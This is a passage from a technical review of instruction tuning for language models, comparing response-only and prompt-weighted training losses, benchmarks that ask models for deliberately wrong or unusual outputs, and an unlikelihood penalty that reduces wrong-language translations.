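| MT-Bench | 1.18 | 1.34 | 1.46 | 0.93 |

Instruction words influenced more of the response in the tuned model, and even more when people judged that the response had followed the instruction. A response counted as following the instruction if it addressed what the user wanted, even if it contained factual errors.

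The comparison between the two models is hard to interpret because each was scored on its own responses. If LLaMA drifts off the subject, its later words will depend less on the instruction, whatever caused the drift. Scoring both models on the same response would separate a change in how the model processes the instruction from a change in what it writes.

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) suggests that much of the mechanism for using instructions is already in the base model. It identified the 20 attention heads (the separate units that compute attention within a layer) that do most to represent the current task, once for prompts with instructions and once for prompts with solved examples. The two sets shared only 7 heads in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in the larger Llama 3 model, and these numbers were the same before and after post-training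 (all the training that follows pretraining).

The experiments with stripped-down definitions left solved examples in the prompt. If models infer tasks from examples and from instructions in largely different ways, a T5 model could have relied on the examples when its definition was uninformative. Its good score would then be weak evidence of how well it could use a definition.

A tuned model can also be more sensitive to instructions without depending more on every part of the prompt. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested how models respond when the prompt expresses a belief that contradicts what they learned in training. Most base models adopted the stated belief at least as often as their tuned versions did. Qwen3-8B was an exception, with the tuned version agreeing with the prompt 18.1 percent more. A user's mistaken belief is not an instruction, so a tuned model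 that resists it may be doing what its developers want.

### Instructions missing in training and in use

The experiments with altered training data show what a model can learn without good instructions. Researchers can only find out whether it uses instructions by changing them after training.

Response tuning trains a model on responses alone, with no instructions in the template, but at test time the tuned models wrote about whatever the user requested. They could not have won 43 percent of the comparisons by ignoring the request, because a good response on the wrong subject would nearly always lose. They used instructions nearly as well as the models trained with instructions did.

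Kung and Peng's results include two similar cases. They trained models with correct examples, wrong examples or no examples, then tested all three kinds with wrong examples in the prompt. All three performed worse. Even the models trained with wrong examples used the answers in the prompt's examples, although doing so would not have helped them during training.

Alpaca had not been tuned on NatInst-V2. Its average score on free-text tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8 when the definitions were removed. On classification tasks, reducing the definition to a list of answers lowered the score only from 45.1 to 41.7. LLaMA had lost just 3 points on free text when the definitions were missing from both training and testing, because training on similar tasks could make up for them. Alpaca had no such training, so it needed the definitions more.

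These tests all remove information, so a model does worse simply because the task is no longer clear. A stricter test keeps the input the same and changes the instruction so that the usual response becomes wrong. A model that uses only the input will still give that response.

### Asking for the wrong answer

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, ran this test on five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion weights. They gave each model the same input with two instructions. For multiple-choice questions, one instruction was to pick the correct option and the other was to pick an incorrect one. For reviews and similar texts, the second instruction was to give the opposite of the true sentiment, and for arithmetic problems it was to give twice the answer.

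Their failure rate counts only the inputs that the model handles correctly under the normal instruction:

failure rate = P(usual answer under the changed instruction | correct answer under the normal one)

If a model answers 80 questions correctly and still gives the correct answer to 60 of them when told to answer incorrectly, its failure rate is 75 percent. This keeps lack of knowledge from passing as obedience, since a model that doesn't know the right answer will often pick a wrong one by accident. The table gives averages over three wordings of each instruction:

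| Model size | Reading comprehension | School science | Movie reviews | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 95.7% | 79.8% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2B | 98.0% | 92.1% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4B | 80.7% | 36.1% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9B | 25.1% | 20.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27B | 4.2% | 0.5% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

Telling the smallest models to give wrong answers in reading comprehension had almost no effect. This could not be seen from their normal accuracy. The 2B model got 81 percent of the questions right whether it was told to answer correctly or incorrectly.

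The 9B model's average failure rates in the table for reading comprehension and movie reviews don't show that it was following the instruction. They are almost exactly what a model would get by choosing at random, which is 25 percent on questions with four options and 50 percent on reviews with two labels. The result for the reviews also depended heavily on wording, with a standard deviation of 37 points across the three versions. Only the 27B model complied reliably on all the multiple-choice and sentiment datasets.

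The arithmetic results are less regular. The largest model solved 97 percent of the MultiArith problems but failed more often than the 9B model to double the answer. The 0.8B model solved only about 16 of the 180 problems, so its failure rate is based on very few cases.

The design also made the task harder. Farajidizaji and Raina turned off written-out reasoning, and for multiple-choice questions and sentiment they looked only at the first token of the answer. The model therefore had to work out the correct option and avoid it without writing out any reasoning. A small model might register the instruction, as the robot models did, but be unable to do both steps at once. Farajidizaji and Raina note that their measure shows when models fail but not why.

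### Unusual requests to larger models

Larger models also have trouble with instructions that go against their training. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and several universities, contains 1,012 requests in Chinese and English that its developers wrote by reversing common habits in supervised tuning data. For instance, annotators tend to write neatly formatted responses, so one request asks for advice on several aspects of a subject without bullet points, lists or paragraph breaks. Other language models judged the responses and, after some adjustment, agreed with human experts 98 percent of the time.

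The models are from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, but the results by type of request are still informative. These are some of the English scores, in percent:

| Type of request | Qwen3-235B Instruct | Qwen3-235B Thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code without comments | 85.4 | 79.7 | 82.9 |
| Unconventional formatting | 21.7 | 57.9 | 68.4 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 21.9 | 58.4 | 78.9 |
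| Counterfactual answers | 51.9 | 68.5 | 82.1 |
| Instruction changed partway through | 59.3 | 64.8 | 84.6 |
| All eight types | 40.3 | 54.2 | 75.7 |

Unlike the Instruct model, the Thinking model writes out its reasoning before it responds. Reasoning seems to help most with deliberately wrong answers, which require the model to produce the right one first. It didn't help with leaving comments out of code, which requires no intermediate step. This supports the suspicion that some of the small Qwen3.5 models' failures came from having to answer immediately. But the two Qwen3 models also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

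*Inverse IFEval* attributes the failures to "cognitive inertia" from supervised tuning. That is plausible for formatting, since a model trained on thousands of bulleted responses will assign high probability to bullet points whatever the user says. But DeepSeek-V3.1's score of zero on deliberately wrong answers could instead reflect training for truthfulness, which developers often do in later stages. The benchmark did not compare the same model before and after supervised tuning, so its results can't separate these causes.

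The same problem affects most results on current models. The tuned T5 and BART models, Alpaca, Vicuna and the models that Hewitt and colleagues tuned had only supervised training after pretraining. But OpenAI trained o3 with reinforcement learning, and the developers of Qwen3 and DeepSeek also used it after supervised tuning. Farajidizaji and Raina call their Qwen3.5 models instruction-tuned, but in current model families that label usually covers later stages too. These models' scores depend on the whole sequence of training, so a high or low score can't be attributed to the response-only loss alone.

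The best tuned models now follow precise constraints well, but the average model does much worse. NC-Bench's *Rule Following* leaderboard, based on 12 scenarios, lists an average score of 61.6 percent across 155 models and a top score of 95.8 percent, for Qwen3.7 Max. Twelve scenarios are too few to rank models with similar scores, but the gap between the best and the average is large.

Farajidizaji and Raina cite results from MathIF, a benchmark of math problems with added constraints on the answer. Models with stronger mathematical reasoning did not necessarily follow the constraints better, and a model could solve a problem while still violating them.

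## Adding a loss on the prompt

Tuned models often neglect part of an instruction, which suggests applying the loss to the instruction as well as the response. Several groups have tried this, with conflicting results. The largest reported gain looks much smaller when its source is examined.

### One loss with two weights

Chatterjee and colleagues write the general loss with one weight for prompt tokens, λp, and another for response tokens, λr:

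L = −(1/N) × [λp Σᵢ log p(prompt token i | earlier tokens) + λr Σₜ log p(yₜ | s, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

Here *N* is the number of tokens whose weight is not zero. They call training with this loss weighted instruction tuning. It includes the more familiar losses as special cases:

| Prompt weight | Response weight | Resulting loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | the usual response-only loss |
| 1 | 1 | the full-sequence loss, as in pretraining |
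| between 0 and 1 | 1 | the response loss plus a weighted prompt loss |
| above 0 | 0 | a prompt-only loss |

In the cuckoo example, the prompt had a loss of 40 nats and the response 2.41. A prompt weight of 0.01 adds 0.4 nats, which is 14 percent of the new total. With a weight of 0.24, the prompt accounts for 80 percent of the total. The effect of a given weight therefore depends on how long the prompt is.

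The prompt term, −log p(s) − log p(x | s), does not depend on the response, so shuffling the responses among the prompts would not change its value. It trains the model to write requests like those in the data, not to carry them out. The second part, −log p(x | s), does reward the model for using the instruction, but only to predict what the user will write next. For example, German text is more likely after a request to translate from German.

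The prompt loss can improve the answers only indirectly, through the weights that both terms share. One way is regularization, which means limiting how closely a model fits its training data. If the weights are also trained to predict prompts, they are less free to specialize in reproducing a few thousand particular responses. Training the model to predict legal questions or Yoruba sentences may also improve its representations, the internal states it later uses to respond to them.

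### Small weights and short responses

Until January 2024, OpenAI's fine-tuning service had a prompt loss weight that defaulted to 0.01. OpenAI said this weight could stabilize training when responses were short. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found no published test of this claim and ran one. They tuned LLaMA 1 7B and LLaMA 2 7B on three versions of the Alpaca data, using ten prompt weights from 0 to 1, and tested the 60 models on 13 benchmarks.

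The average response was 3.3 times as long as the prompt in the original data and 7.8 times as long in a cleaned version. Neither version showed a significant relationship between the prompt weight and the scores, although the statistical model did not fit these two datasets properly. In the third version, the response was only 0.08 times as long as the prompt, and the weight did affect the scores. Scores on three multiple-choice tests and a short-answer test were highest at weights between 0.01 and 0.1, but the differences were less than two percentage points. On the two benchmarks that call for long responses, scores rose with the weight until it was near 1, gaining about 20 points in all. The six translation tests showed no clear pattern.

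To combine these results, Huerta-Enochian and Ko rescaled each benchmark so that its lowest score became 0 and its highest 1. The fitted curve peaked at a prompt weight of 0.24. This is a compromise between benchmarks with different best weights, and the rescaling makes a two-point difference on one test count as much as a 20-point difference on another.

The result is also harder to interpret because they made the short-response data by reversing examples with long responses. The original answer became part of the prompt, and the model had to predict the question. A loss on these prompts therefore trains the model on Alpaca's answers, which average far more words than its questions. This alone could explain the 20-point rise on long responses, since a model trained only to write short questions gets little practice at writing long answers. The prompts in most real datasets don't contain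 such answers.

They repeated the experiment on two other datasets, UltraFeedback and Dolly, whose prompts and responses are closer in length. The turned-around versions again gave the best results at intermediate weights. On the original versions, scores seemed to rise with the weight, but less strongly. These tests are more realistic, and they provide modest evidence for a prompt loss.

The experiments are evidence against OpenAI's explanation, because small nonzero prompt weights made the training loss fluctuate more, not less, with the short-response data. Huerta-Enochian and Ko instead suggest two kinds of regularization. Small prompt weights kept the tuned model closer to the base model, and larger ones reduced memorization. When given training prompts, the models reproduced the training responses with a BLEU score that stayed near 80 for prompt weights up to about 0.1 and fell at higher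 weights.

They also tried four standard regularizers, including weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The best prompt weight beat all four on the rescaled scores, by 0.855 to 0.812 for LLaMA 1 and by 0.894 to 0.837 for LLaMA 2. On plain averages it scored slightly lower, at 0.506 against 0.507 and 0.537 against 0.541. They prefer the rescaled scores because a few benchmarks dominate the plain average, but the plain averages weaken the claim that no other regularizer can replace a prompt loss, as does having only one training run per condition.

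### Instruction modelling and overfitting

Shi and colleagues gave every token except the template markers a weight of 1, which they call instruction modelling. The table shows how often Llama 2 7B, tuned on seven datasets, beat text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval 1.0, with GPT-4 as the judge. It also includes NEFTune, which keeps the usual loss but adds random noise to the vectors that represent the input tokens.

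| Training data | Response-only loss | Response-only loss with noise | Instruction modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less MMLU Chat | 4.42% | 6.22% | 9.78% |
| Less Tydiqa | 5.12% | 8.35% | 10.10% |
| Alpagasus Dolly 3k | 13.42% | 14.04% | 15.11% |
| Alpagasus Alpaca 5k | 16.29% | 21.37% | 19.52% |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 21.54% | 31.61% | 30.77% |
| Less BBH ICL | 36.20% | 39.81% | 44.15% |
| LIMA | 33.06% | 30.51% | 32.94% |

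The win rate more than doubled, to 9.78 percent, on Less MMLU Chat, a set of 13,533 examples chosen by the LESS method, whose selections for MMLU tend to have single-letter responses. A model that trains only on those responses gets little practice at writing prose, and the loss on the prompts probably provides some. But the new win rate is still less than a third of the rate with LIMA's 1,030 examples and the usual loss. A developer who wants good open-ended answers would gain far more from better data than from a prompt loss.

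On 18 other benchmarks, instruction modelling raised the average score by 0.5 to 2.5 points with all seven datasets. With six of them, the tuned model still scored below the untuned one, which averaged 49.3. On these tasks, the prompt loss mainly reduced the drop in scores caused by tuning.

Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to less overfitting. They tuned one model on LIMA with each loss and measured both models' loss on responses only. Instruction modelling gave a higher loss on the training data, 1.45 against 1.37, and a lower loss on a sample of Tülu-v2, 1.17 against 1.32. A model that fits its training responses less closely but predicts new ones better has overfitted less, so this is good evidence for their explanation. However, LIMA is also the one dataset in the table where the prompt loss did not raise the win rate, so the lower loss on new responses did not lead the judge to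 prefer the model's own answers more often.

The results with noise fit the same explanation. Random noise contains no information about requests, yet it raised the win rate on the same six datasets, and on two of them it helped more than the prompt loss did. Much of the prompt loss's benefit may therefore come from some kind of regularization rather than from learning to predict instructions.

Shi and colleagues also tried a regularizer that penalizes differences between the model's predictions and those of the base model. On the Alpagasus Dolly 9k data, it restored the average on the 18 benchmarks to 49.31, almost exactly the untuned score. But the win rate on a harder version of AlpacaEval fell from 2.28 to 0.04 percent, also close to the untuned model's. The penalty seems to have prevented most of the tuning from taking effect.

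"Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions" found that instruction modelling helped most when prompts were long, responses were short and examples were few. In samples of different sizes from Tülu-v2, with prompts about ten times as long as responses, the gain grew as the number of examples fell. The paper does not propose instruction modelling as a general replacement for the usual loss.

### The reported gain of 6.55 percent

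Chatterjee and colleagues ran the largest comparison. They varied both loss weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, leaving out the case where both are zero, which gave 35 combinations. They tried each combination on five base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets (LIMA, a cleaned version of Alpaca, and 150,000 examples from Tülu-v2), producing 525 tuned models. They tested the models on MMLU, AlpacaEval, IFEval, BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks) and MT-Bench (conversations of several turns, graded by another model). With the best weights for each model and dataset, the average score was 6.55 percent higher than with the usual loss. One of the 15 gains in this average contains an arithmetic error, and correcting it raises the average to about 6.8 percent.

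But they chose the best weights using the same benchmark scores they used to measure the gain. The best of 35 models will usually beat any particular one of them, even if all 35 losses are equally good and the scores differ only by chance. For the same reason, it means little that the usual loss didn't have the best average score in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. If all 35 pairs of weights were equally good, any given pair would have about a 65 percent chance of never scoring best.

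Several of the paper's other counts look different when compared with the share of options they cover. Chatterjee and colleagues report that a nonzero prompt weight was best in 43 of 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, and conclude that ignoring the prompt is a mistake. But a prompt weight of zero was best in the other 32 (43 percent), although only 5 of the 35 options (14 percent) use it. The researchers also stress that a response weight of 1 was best in only 24 percent of cases, but it makes up only 17 percent of the options. Response weights of 0.4 or more were best in 73 percent of cases and make up 69 percent of the options.

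The five runs with a prompt weight of zero can also be used to estimate the noise. In these runs, changing the response weight multiplies the whole loss, and therefore every gradient, by a constant. Optimizers such as Adam and AdamW rescale each update, so the constant nearly cancels out. Chatterjee and colleagues give the learning rate and weight decay but do not name their optimizer. If they used one of this type, as is usual for language models, the five runs are nearly repetitions of the same experiment.

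Yet the results of these runs differ. For Mistral 7B on the cleaned Alpaca data, the best of the five has an average score 13 percent higher than the worst. Llama 3 8B tuned on LIMA won 26 percent of its AlpacaEval comparisons with the usual loss, but between 36 and 39 percent with the four rescaled versions of that loss. Across all 15 combinations in Chatterjee and colleagues' published scores, picking the best of the five runs gives an average apparent gain of 1.9 percent over the usual loss, even though none of the runs uses a prompt loss.

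We can roughly extend this estimate to the full search of 35 runs. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best of five runs should beat a typical run by 1.16 standard deviations, and the best of 35 should beat it by 2.1. A gain of 1.9 percent from five runs would then become about 3.4 percent from 35, or 2.4 percent if we leave out the odd Llama 3 8B result. Picking the best of many noisy runs could therefore account for a third to a half of the reported gain.

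Much of the rest comes from one benchmark. Six of the 15 gains exceed 10 percent. One of them belongs to Llama 3 8B on LIMA, where the usual loss had its unusually bad run. In the other five, most of the gain is on IFEval, and the model tuned with the usual loss had scored below the untuned model. Llama 3.2 1B on Tülu-v2 is an example:

| Benchmark | Untuned | Usual loss | Prompt weight 0.6, response weight 1 |
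|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14.65 | 26.93 | 26.86 |
| BBH | 24.39 | 28.26 | 27.06 |
| AlpacaEval | 1.99 | 15.40 | 9.57 |
| IFEval | 18.71 | 4.80 | 24.34 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 2.96 | 3.90 | 3.86 |

Chatterjee and colleagues count this as a 10.5 percent gain in their averages, although four of the five scores fell and the AlpacaEval win rate dropped by more than a third.

The improvement on IFEval is too large and regular to be noise. On Tülu-v2, the usual loss left all three Llama models with IFEval scores between 4.8 and 8.2, while every combination with two nonzero weights gave more than 20. Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that the fall in prompt probability caused the low scores, but it also occurred in Gemma and Mistral, whose IFEval scores rose after tuning on the same data with the usual loss. A problem with formatting or with ending the response could also cause such low scores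 in some models and not others, so the scores alone don't identify the cause.

The full-sequence loss gave the best average in only one of the 15 combinations, Llama 3.2 1B on the cleaned Alpaca data, and that result looks like an accident. Its IFEval score was 27.5, but lowering either weight from 1 to 0.8 gave 9.2 or 7.6. It is hard to see why such a small change in the loss would have so large an effect.

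Fixing the weights in advance better shows what a developer could expect. With a prompt weight of 0.2 and a response weight of 0.8, which are within the range that Chatterjee and colleagues recommend, the average gain is 2.3 percent and the median is 1 percent, but the score falls in 7 of the 15 combinations. The full-sequence loss gives an average gain of about 1.5 percent and lowers the score in 8 combinations, including those for four of the five models tuned on LIMA.

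They also continued training all 525 models with direct preference optimization. The gain was 8 percent when they picked the best weights again afterward, and 2.4 percent when they kept the weights that had been best before preference training. The smaller figure is closer to a fair test because those weights were not chosen using the final scores, although the benchmarks are the same.

Chatterjee and colleagues found that models trained with lower response weights were less sensitive to misspellings and rewordings of the prompt. This is desirable if the models understand the request just as well. But a model that depends less on its prompt would also be less sensitive to changes in it, so sensitivity is hard to interpret without also measuring the quality of the answers.

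### The conflict over length

Shi et al. and Huerta-Enochian and Ko found that a prompt loss matters most when responses are short compared with prompts. Chatterjee et al. seem to have found the opposite, since their best prompt weights were higher for datasets with relatively long responses.

The second finding is a rank correlation of 0.5 across only three datasets. With three untied items, a rank correlation can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1, so this is the weakest positive result possible. The average best prompt weights were 0.20 for Tülu-v2, 0.35 for LIMA and 0.36 for the cleaned Alpaca data, so the last two hardly differ. The datasets also range from about 1,000 to 150,000 examples, and the number of passes through the data varied from five to one.

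Even if the correlation is real, the findings can be compatible, because the best weight and the benefit of using it are different quantities. The prompt's influence relative to the response depends roughly on:

(λp × prompt length) / (λr × response length)

Suppose the response weight λr is 1. With a 100-token prompt and a 10-token response, a prompt weight of 0.1 gives the two parts equal total weight. With a 10-token prompt and a 100-token response, even a prompt weight of 1 gives the prompt only a tenth of the response's total. When responses are longer, the prompt loss may therefore need a higher weight to have any effect, even though there is less to gain from it.

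Huerta-Enochian and Ko also found this pattern when they fitted a flexible curve to results from Alpaca data with several ratios of response length to prompt length. The estimated best prompt weight was 0.155 when prompts and responses were equally long, and 0.239 when responses were twice as long. At ratios of 2.5 and above, the estimate moved to one end or the other of the range of weights, but the predicted scores hardly changed with the weight. They describe these estimates as an exercise rather than firm recommendations.

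### Prompts in less familiar languages

A prompt loss might help more when the prompts contain something the model needs to learn. Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages*, tested this with 30,000 school math problems that GPT-4o had written and solved in nine languages. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on this data with and without a loss on the prompt, and tested each model on 250 questions per language:

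| Test language | Response-only loss | Loss on prompt and response |
|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 19.6% | 25.6% |
| Igbo | 23.6% | 22.0% |
| Hausa | 32.8% | 32.4% |
| Swahili | 50.8% | 54.4% |
| Zulu | 21.6% | 24.0% |
| English | 69.2% | 65.6% |
| French | 53.2% | 51.6% |

They report an average of 31.8 percent for the five African languages with the prompt loss and 29.7 percent without it. Including English and French reduces the difference to 0.7 points, 39.4 against 38.7. We would expect this pattern if the prompt loss acts as a little extra pretraining in languages the model knows poorly.

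But the evidence is weak. Yoruba accounts for more than half of the combined improvement in the African languages, and scores in two of the five fell slightly. With 250 questions per language and one model per condition, a two-point difference in the African average is only slightly larger than its standard error, which doesn't include variation between training runs. Ogundepo and colleagues also checked 100 of the generated prompts and found unnatural phrasing, wrong words and grammatical errors. A loss on such prompts trains the model to reproduce those errors too.

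### Training on prompts alone

With a response weight of zero, the model learns to write requests and never trains on an answer. Chatterjee and colleagues found that training this way on Tülu-v2 improved most benchmark scores over the untuned models, but not the AlpacaEval scores. With the two smaller datasets, the improvements were mainly on IFEval. The researchers suggest that developers might be able to teach instruction following from large collections of prompts without paying for responses.

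The individual scores make this doubtful. After Llama 3 8B was trained on the cleaned Alpaca data with a prompt weight of 0.2, its IFEval score rose from 21.8 to 29.6, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 17.1 to 0.9 percent and its MMLU score fell from 51.9 to 29.1. A useless response can satisfy some of IFEval's constraints, such as a word limit, by accident, so a higher IFEval score is weak evidence of instruction following when the model almost never gives a good answer.

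In one exception, training on LIMA's prompts alone raised Gemma 2 2B's AlpacaEval win rate from 8.7 percent to between 27 and 29 percent, depending on the weight, compared with 35 percent for the usual loss. LIMA has so few examples that the training may have changed the model only slightly, and the base model may have needed little more than a shift toward the style of questions and answers. Hewitt and colleagues' experiments with responses alone support a similar account of how a small amount of tuning works. However, prompt-only training on the cleaned Alpaca data lowered Gemma's win rate to about 1.5 percent, so the effect is not reliable.

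Rescaling should have little effect in prompt-only training either, since only one term remains in the loss. Most of the five prompt-only runs for each model and dataset were fairly close, but Mistral's AlpacaEval win rate on Tülu-v2 varied from 4.1 to 13.0 percent, so small differences between such models mean little.

### Models that have to fill in prompts

A loss on the prompt is easiest to justify when writing prompts is part of the model's job. Diffusion language models are a clear example. They start with hidden tokens and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides, instead of writing from left to right. Researchers call the hidden tokens "masked", meaning that the model has to predict them. This differs from a loss mask, which leaves tokens out of the loss.

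Developers of diffusion models such as LLaDA and Dream usually hide only response tokens during supervised tuning, so the models always see the complete prompt. In *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models*, Fujinuma and Sakaguchi (2026) tested whether such models could fill in missing parts of a prompt template, given solved examples. The public version of LLaDA filled most of the gap with end-of-text tokens. On a set of school math problems, Dream's accuracy was 79.3 percent with ordinary solved examples, but adding text it had filled in lowered this to 54.3 percent.

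They then tuned the models with tokens hidden anywhere in the sequence. For each example, they drew a proportion between 0 and 1 at random, hid that share of all the tokens, and averaged the loss over the hidden ones. The models graded other models' responses, and the researchers measured how well the grades correlated with human ratings when the model had itself filled in part of the grading prompt.

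On BigGen-Bench, a varied set of 2,780 grading examples, LLaDA's correlation was 0.08 without further tuning, 0.41 after tuning with only response tokens hidden, and 0.55 after tuning with tokens hidden in both the prompt and the response. On SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries, the correlations were 0.09, 0.50 and 0.47, so hiding prompt tokens did not help by itself. Adding a second stage that hid only response tokens raised the 0.47 to 0.54.

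Some of the filled-in prompts were unlike instructions a person would write. In one grading scale, LLaDA replaced descriptions such as "poor overall" with numbers such as 1.2 and 4.8. Fujinuma and Sakaguchi think this helped because it encouraged the model to give decimal scores, which matched human ratings better. The experiment shows that training on prompts can teach a model to write useful ones, but not that a left-to-right model would follow instructions better after the same kind of training.

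### When a prompt loss is worth trying

A prompt loss is most likely to help on a small dataset with long prompts and short responses, such as a few thousand documents, each with a one-word label. The response-only loss can overfit quickly on such data, and a prompt loss may limit the damage to the model's other abilities. A prompt loss is also reasonable when the prompts are good examples of a language or subject that the model handles poorly, or when the model will itself write prompts.

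Adding a loss on the prompt is unlikely to help much when responses are long and the dataset is large. It also risks exposing private prompts, because models tuned with a loss on all tokens reproduced more of their training prompts in every comparison Furukawa and Oprea made.

For short responses, weights of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 would cover most of the range in which Huerta-Enochian and Ko saw a difference. A developer should choose among them on one set of tasks and measure the gain on another, with several training runs for each weight. A run with the usual loss and fewer passes through the data would also be useful. If the prompt loss helps only by reducing overfitting, stopping earlier might do the same without teaching the model to write the user's side of the conversation.

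## Training the response to depend on the instruction

A loss on the prompt trains a model to predict instructions, but it doesn't directly reward a response for fitting its instruction. Several other methods do. Most of them give the model the same text with two different instructions, so that a model whose predictions don't depend on the instruction has a higher loss.

### Translation into the wrong language

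Ignored instructions are easy to count in translation because a program can detect the language of an output. In *Building accurate translation-tailored large language models with language-aware instruction tuning*, Zan, Ding and colleagues (2025) tuned LLaMA 2 7B on 51,000 sentence pairs for translation between English and German and between English and Chinese. They then requested translations in ten directions missing from the tuning data. The model used the wrong language for 90.8 percent of translations from German to French and 99.3 percent of those from French to German. In a 2024 version of the paper, the rates for the original LLaMA 7B were 93.8 and 99.5 percent in the same two directions.

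Zan and colleagues suspect that next-token pretraining leads models to overlook key information in instructions. The tuning data suggest a more specific explanation. When the input was German or Chinese, the target was always English, so the model could ignore the request without raising its loss. When the input was English, the target could be German or Chinese, so using the request could lower the loss by up to 0.69 nats.

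The percentages of wrong-language outputs mostly fit this explanation. The last column shows the effect of a remedy that Zan and colleagues developed:

| Direction | Untuned LLaMA 2 | Translation tuning | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 90.0 | 10.7 | 6.6 |
| English to Russian | 86.6 | 6.7 | 2.6 |
| English to Japanese | 98.7 | 27.9 | 2.3 |
| English to Ukrainian | 90.8 | 60.4 | 3.2 |
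| German to French | 84.0 | 90.8 | 6.7 |
| French to German | 85.6 | 99.3 | 31.7 |

Ordinary tuning greatly reduced the errors for three of the four directions out of English, although the tuning data contained no Czech, Russian or Japanese. It made the errors more common in translation between German and French. The error rates count output in any wrong language, so they don't confirm that the model wrote English instead.

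A second experiment again tuned the model only on translation to and from English, using Dutch, Italian and Romanian, and tested it on the six directions among those three languages. The model answered in the wrong language 65.0 percent of the time. The 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA 2 did so 57.9 percent of the time, so using a somewhat larger model didn't solve the problem.

### Penalizing the response under a wrong instruction

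The remedy is a short second stage of tuning. Zan and colleagues take a training example and replace its instruction with one for another direction, leaving the input and response unchanged. A Romanian sentence and its English translation might then appear with a request to translate from English to Italian. The training lowers the probability of the English response after this wrong instruction, while continuing to raise it after the right one:

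L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | s, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − α Σₜ log [1 − p(yₜ | s̃, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

Here *s̃* is the wrong instruction and α is 0.05. The second sum is an unlikelihood loss, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019 to make models assign less probability to text they should not produce. Zan and colleagues trained with the combined loss for 100 steps of 8 examples each. On the Dutch, Italian and Romanian data, the errors had nearly disappeared after about 40 steps.

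The formula needs to penalize each token separately because a penalty on the whole sentence would be much weaker. The derivative of −log(1 − p) with respect to the token's score is p, so it is 0.9 for a wrong-language token with a probability of 0.9 and shrinks toward zero as the token becomes unlikely. A penalty on the whole sentence would use −log(1 − P), where P is the product of the token probabilities. For 30 tokens with probabilities of 0.9, P is only 0.04, and the derivative for each token's score is about 0.004, roughly 200 times smaller. For a response with a loss of 24 nats, as in the earlier translation example, P is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, and the sentence-level penalty would have practically no effect.

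Averaged over all test directions, the wrong-language rates fell as follows:

| Model | First experiment (German, Chinese) | Second experiment (Dutch, Italian, Romanian) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B (2024 version) | 41.9% to 12.0% | 92.5% to 0.3% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 29.9% to 5.6% | 65.0% to 2.6% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 19.9% to 1.5% | 33.7% to 3.2% |

With LLaMA 2, the average translation score rose from 19.2 to 24.3 BLEU in the first experiment and from 5.1 to 14.7 in the second. Almost all of this gain seems to come from choosing the right language. When Zan and colleagues compared only the sentences that the ordinarily tuned model had already translated into the right language, both models averaged 88.4 on a learned measure of translation quality. Scores for translation directions that were in the tuning data fell slightly, from 28.5 to 28.0 BLEU.

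The penalty works because the altered examples contain information that the original data lacked. For example, one might pair a German sentence with a request for Chinese and penalize the English response, which shows that an English translation of the sentence can be wrong.

Teacher forcing makes the penalty somewhat crude. Once "I mean, let's be" is in the context, "honest" is a sensible next word even if the user wanted Italian, but the loss penalizes it too. This might help a model switch out of English after starting in it by mistake, or it might make its English worse. Zan and colleagues found that larger values of α slightly reduced translation quality, and they suspect overfitting to the penalty.

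### Moving the instruction after the input

A simpler change is to put the instruction after the input. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) were concerned that a model would fail to follow an instruction when a long input came after it. In *Instruction Position Matters in Sequence Generation with Large Language Models*, they tuned BLOOMZ and LLaMA models with both orders, using the response-only loss for both.

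In translation directions missing from the tuning data, putting the instruction last raised the average score from 14.3 to 16.2 BLEU for LLaMA 7B and from 19.1 to 20.2 for LLaMA 13B. For German to French, LLaMA 13B rose from 4.9 to 14.6, but LLaMA 7B rose only from 3.0 to 3.2. LLaMA 13B became slightly worse at translating Czech, Japanese, Ukrainian and Russian into English. Summaries of news articles, whose inputs averaged about a thousand tokens, improved by 0.6 to 1.9 points on ROUGE-L.

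Two linguists also judged 1,000 translations from English to Chinese. They found invented content or a failure to translate in 4.8 percent of outputs when the instruction came first and 1.7 percent when it came last. One source sentence said to connect an e-reader to a power source "by doing one of the following:". The model given the instruction first continued the text as a base model would, inventing two ways to connect it.

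Liu and colleagues explain the improvement with Bayes' rule. The exact probability of a response can be factored in two ways, corresponding to the two orders:

Instruction last: p(y | s, x) = p(y) × [p(x | y) / p(x)] × [p(s | x, y) / p(s | x)]

Instruction first: p(y | s, x) = p(y) × [p(s | y) / p(s)] × [p(x | s, y) / p(x | s)]

They then assume that the first bracket in each line is about 1, and treat the denominator of the second bracket as a constant. This leaves p(y) × p(s | x, y) when the instruction is last and p(y) × p(x | s, y) when it is first. They conclude that putting the instruction last emphasizes recognizing the instruction, while putting it first emphasizes covering the input.

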